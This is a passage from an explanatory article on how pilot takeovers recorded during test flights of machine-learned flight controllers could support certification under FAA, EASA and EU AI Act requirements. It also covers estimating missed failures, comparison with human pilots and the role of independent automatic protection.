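The specifications respond to the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems log events automatically and let people override or stop them. The Act applies to aviation through EASA's own rules, so companies will have to wait for the final wording. The current requirements concern the ability to intervene, so a company could meet them by showing that the off switch works, without reporting how often anyone had used it.

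SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for learned systems, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Its current status is unclear. In 2024 EASA said it was still in progress and the FAA gave no publication date, and EASA's September 2026 paper does not mention it. An applicant would have to agree with the authority on which version to use, if any, and on what it requires for oversight, recording and interventions.

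| Document | Human oversight | Recording and monitoring in service | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap, 2024 | An ordinary human factors matter unless AI adds new risks | The aircraft's normal safety programme covers it; designers may record data for retraining | No mention |
| EASA overview, 2026 | A workable role, with training, alerts, override and recovery | Companies should detect incidents, worsening performance and unexpected behaviour | Ability to override, with no count |
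| AI Act duties behind EASA's 2025 proposal | People can override or stop the system | Automatic event logs | Ability to intervene, with no count |

The first European approvals may not produce intervention records. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected them to go to systems that warn pilots about overrunning a runway, followed by systems that detect other traffic. Neither kind of system flies the aircraft, so the closest equivalent to an intervention would be a pilot ignoring a warning.

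### What an intervention does to a test flight

Approval programmes include several kinds of flying, and a takeover has different consequences in each. Joslin wants military teams to use PIRS in both of their main test stages. In Defense Acquisition, he writes that developmental testing checks whether the aircraft can operate in its intended missions. Operational testing, as he describes it, checks whether the aircraft can carry out those missions in a realistic environment, including unforeseen situations. Under his proposal, an intervention shows where a fix or more testing is needed and does not count as a failed flight.

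In operational testing, a careful safety pilot is likely to take over sooner in more unusual situations. The team then cannot observe how the controller would have handled them, although this stage is supposed to include such situations.

In US civil certification, most new aircraft designs also have to complete *function and reliability* flights to give reasonable assurance that the aircraft and its equipment are reliable and work properly. The flights must total at least 150 hours, or 300 if the aircraft has a new type of turbine engine. The rule does not set a permitted number of takeovers, so an applicant and the FAA would have to agree on how to treat any that occur. These flights were never meant to prove the probability targets. Even 300 hours without a failure would only bound the failure rate at about one per 100 hours, which is ten million times the target for catastrophic failures.

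For drones, the FAA has used reliability tests that give a clearer answer. Its criteria for the Matternet M2, a delivery drone it certified in 2022, required a series of flights without any failure that led to loss of control, loss of the aircraft, departure from the permitted area or an emergency landing outside the recovery area. Once an aircraft had started the tests, the company had to report every flight that aircraft made. It also had to show that the pilot could reroute the drone and safely end a flight.

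An ordinary intervention could therefore be part of a successful M2 test. The criteria also ruled out tests that needed exceptional skill or alertness from the pilot, so such an intervention would count against the drone. This distinction makes sense for learned controllers, and PIRS partly captures it by separating improvised responses from existing procedures. Drones are likely to be the first large source of records, because the FAA wants to gain experience with lower-risk aircraft before moving to airliners. EASA likewise wants to encourage "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

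After approval, interventions become part of monitoring. The FAA would include learned software in the programme that monitors the rest of the aircraft in service. The data would show how quickly a deficiency needs correcting, and the designer could also use them to train a new version. A pilot's takeover would be a reason to investigate, and a rising rate of takeovers might mean that the aircraft was encountering conditions its developer had not considered.

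A company can also collect evidence without giving the software control. The blog post on Issue 03 mentions "shadow operations", in which the system runs during real operations to gather data. If a human is flying, there are no interventions to record, but engineers can log every moment when the software would have done something different. However, these logs don't show how the software would handle the results of its own commands. A controller that would slowly drift off course looks fine in shadow operations because the pilot keeps the aircraft on course.

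### The case for equivalence with a human pilot

Joslin wants flight testers to decide whether an AI system is a reliable substitute for a human pilot, with equivalent or better performance and safety. An argument from intervention records to that conclusion needs five premises:

1. The test flights represent service.
2. Pilots made every needed intervention, and the team recorded it.
3. The tested software is the approved software.
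4. The aircraft would be as safe without the person.
5. There is a comparable record for human pilots.

The regulations do not set the human pilot as the standard. The FAA treats AI as an algorithm and warns that describing it as a kind of person blurs who is responsible. When software takes over a task, responsibility for doing it safely moves from the pilot to the designer. The safety assessment for an airliner does not set a probability target for the crew's mistakes, so the designer may have to meet a stricter standard than the pilot did, and a controller that is better than the average pilot could still fail to qualify.

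The comparison is still worth making because EASA holds that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations, and passengers would reasonably want to know whether replacing a pilot had made them less safe.

### Test flights and service flights

Test flights usually leave out much of what an aircraft encounters in service. In the hypothetical Have Leash test, a human flies the aircraft into and out of the test range, so the network never takes off or lands. According to Hobbs and colleagues, some flights could use a simulated lead aircraft to save money and avoid the risk of a collision. A record with no interventions would then come partly from formation flights without a real lead aircraft.

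A company that has tested only daytime formation flight can apply for a narrower approval covering only that, and EASA would assess the controller within its declared operating conditions. The Matternet criteria similarly tied testing to routes typical of the planned service and to the worst permitted combinations of weight, wind, temperature and other conditions.

This answer works only for conditions that the company can list and the crew can check. For conditions nobody thought to list, such as glare from a new solar farm, the company needs evidence that the controller, or a system monitoring it, will detect that they are unfamiliar and hand over control in time.

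### Failures that nobody recorded

The second premise is false for the invented log, where pilots missed two of the ten failures. It is probably false for most real logs too, and automatic protection can hide further failures by acting before the pilot does.

The company can search the data from every flight, as the invented team did. It can also estimate how many failures the search missed by having two people examine the recordings separately. If the first finds a failures, the second finds b, and c appear on both lists:

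estimated total = a × b / c

Suppose the first reviewer of the invented flights finds eight failures, the second finds nine, and seven of these are the same. Together they have found ten, and the estimated total is 8 × 9 / 7, or about 10.3, so there is probably little left to find. If only two had been the same, the reviewers would have found 15, and the estimated total would be 36.

The formula assumes the reviewers work independently and every failure is equally easy to find. In practice, both reviewers will find the obvious failures and miss those the recorder didn't capture, so the estimate will usually be too low. It is still much better evidence than the pilots' takeovers alone.

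EASA's September 2026 paper proposes a rule for companies that use AI to search the recordings. The tool may not need its own approval if people fully and independently check its output. If the company relies on unchecked output, the tool should be qualified to a standard that matches the risk. A result of "no missed interventions" is difficult to check without repeating the search, so a tool used to produce it would probably come under the stricter requirement.

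### The tested version and the approved version

When a company uses intervention records to improve a controller, those records become weaker evidence for approving it, because they come from a version the company has replaced. The FAA recognises that having to assure every new version limits how often companies can update.

Freezing the software before a final set of flights works if the controller passes. If it fails on flight 180 of 200, the company must either accept the fault or start the flights again, which gives it a strong incentive to argue that the intervention was unnecessary. Someone outside the development team should therefore decide whether an intervention was needed.

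The system can also change slightly after the last flight. The FAA distinguishes the trained model, a mathematical function, from its implementation on a flight computer. A company might fly a network on a powerful research computer and then round its weights to fit a certified computer. The rounded network will usually give nearly the same commands, but engineers need to check the difference. They can run both networks on all the recorded inputs and look for the largest difference in commands, especially near the moments when pilots took over.

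### Taking the person away

The fourth premise is the weakest. In the invented log, the replay results add up to about 7.4 expected limit breaches in 200 flights with nobody on board, compared with the one breach that occurred with pilots. The record therefore supports approving the controller with a watchful pilot much better than approving it alone.

Not every person on board makes the aircraft safer. Pilots sometimes take over needlessly, and an override can leave the controller in a worse position when it resumes. But the company would have to find enough harmful interventions to outweigh the useful ones, and the invented log contains no harmful ones.

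A more promising reply is to replace the pilot's safety role with automatic protection. An earlier test, Have Raider, suggests how to check whether that would work. Its wingman used conventional software, and its automatic collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have started an escape manoeuvre, while the safety pilot was responsible for avoiding a collision. With such a record, a team can check whether the protection would have acted every time the pilot did, and early enough, and can also identify false alarms.

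A company that keeps the pilot can drop this premise, but it then has to show that an ordinary pilot would do as well as a safety pilot. Test pilots know that the software is experimental, and some keep a hand over the switch. An airline pilot may supervise the same software for years without needing to touch it. EASA says that merely placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it suggests that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. Takeovers by test pilots can't show whether that role is realistic for an ordinary pilot, so the company would need trials with ordinary crews who don't know when the software will fail.

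### Finding a fair human comparison

Until recently, comparisons between learned flight control systems and human pilots relied mostly on guesswork even about the pilots. Valerie Gawron of MITRE, which runs the FAA's federal research centre, points out that the industry had measured pilots in simulators but had never broadly measured how they respond to safety problems on commercial flights.

McCollum's *First-Time Measures of Pilot Performance Have Potential to Transform Aviation Safety* describes MITRE's attempt to fill this gap. The researchers searched data from 30 million flights over five years for stalls and for cases in which two aircraft came too close, which left 16,000 flight records. Recorders on the aircraft had captured alerts, button presses and control inputs, so the researchers could time each step of the recovery and see whether the crew had followed the procedure. They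 also compared the time the crew took with the time available to avoid an accident. They used these results to calculate the probability that a crew would run out of time, make a mistake, or both.

This is a much better baseline than safety reports, because the researchers found the events in the data instead of relying on pilots to report them. But McCollum gives no error rates, so we can't use the account to set the rate that a controller has to beat. The study also covers only two kinds of emergency, with crews flying conventional aircraft.

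Even with the error rates, comparing recoveries would not be enough. The risk depends on two things:

risk per flight = chance of getting into trouble × chance of failing to recover

Suppose human crews get into a certain kind of trouble on one flight in 10,000 and fail to recover 10 percent of the time, so their risk of an unrecovered emergency is one in 100,000 flights. A controller fails to recover only 4 percent of the time but gets into trouble on five flights in 10,000. Its risk is two in 100,000, twice as high, although it is better at recovering. A study that examines only emergencies would miss this difference because it leaves out the flights on which pilots avoided trouble.

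Joslin's 35 safety reports show that pilots rescue automation, but not how often. MITRE's approach could be extended to estimate the rate. Researchers could search ordinary flight data for cases where a crew disconnected the autopilot and then sharply corrected the flight path, and divide the number of cases by the number of flights. They would still need to separate rescues from cases where pilots wanted to fly by hand.

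The other option is to collect the baseline directly, by having human pilots fly the same tasks as the controller with a second pilot ready to take over. This removes most differences in weather, aircraft and task, but similar results still don't prove equivalence. If the controller's failure rate is r꜀, the human's is rₕ, and each makes n flights, a rough 95 percent upper bound on how much worse the controller could be is:

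(r꜀ − rₕ) + 1.645 × √[ r꜀(1 − r꜀)/n + rₕ(1 − rₕ)/n ]

Suppose the controller and the human each fail on four of 200 flights, or 2 percent. The upper bound on the difference between their failure rates is about 2.3 percentage points, so the controller's rate could be more than twice the human's. Lowering the bound to half a point at the same 2 percent failure rate would take about 4,200 flights each. The authority would also have to decide in advance how much worse a controller may be and still count as equivalent, and neither Joslin nor the FAA's roadmap gives a figure.

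### Which claims the records can support

The problems with the equivalence argument don't make intervention records useless for certification. They can support some narrower claims alone, and contribute to others:

| Claim | Are the records enough? | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot can take over and recover in the conditions flown | Yes, for pilots like those in the tests | Nothing more |
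| The controller has a particular weakness | Yes, if the flight data confirm it | Nothing more |
| Common failures are rarer than a stated rate | No | Replay, a search for missed failures and a fixed software version |
| Ordinary pilots can supervise the controller | No | Trials with ordinary crews and unexpected failures |
| The controller is as safe as a human pilot | No | Human flights on the same tasks and an agreed margin |
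| Catastrophic failures are rarer than one in a billion hours | No | Failure analysis, simulation and, probably, independent automatic protection |

The log may be most valuable for the last of these claims, although it is the one that flight testing is least able to prove. Suppose an automatic system keeps the aircraft within its limits whenever the controller fails. A catastrophe then needs two things to go wrong:

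catastrophe rate = rate of controller failures × chance that the protection fails when needed

The invented controller failed on 5 percent of flights. If each flight lasts an hour and every failure would be catastrophic without protection, the protection may fail no more than once in every 50 million times it is needed to meet the one-in-a-billion target. That is demanding, but engineers can analyse a simple protective system far more thoroughly than a neural network. They need the log only to estimate how often the protection would have to act, and a moderate error in that estimate matters less. If the team had missed half the failures, the requirement would tighten to one in 100 million.

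The FAA lists this kind of protection as a research topic and asks why a backup that can guarantee safety shouldn't be the main system. In Have Leash, the filter can't be the main system because it can prevent a collision but can't fly the formation. The FAA also asks how confident anyone can be in the guarantee.

Multiplying the two numbers is valid only if the protection fails independently of the controller. The loss of airspeed data in the invented log may violate this condition. If the controller and its protection rely on the same sensor, a blockage makes the controller fail and disables the protection, so the chance of both failing is close to the chance of a blocked sensor. Engineers should therefore check every event in the log for a cause that would have affected both.
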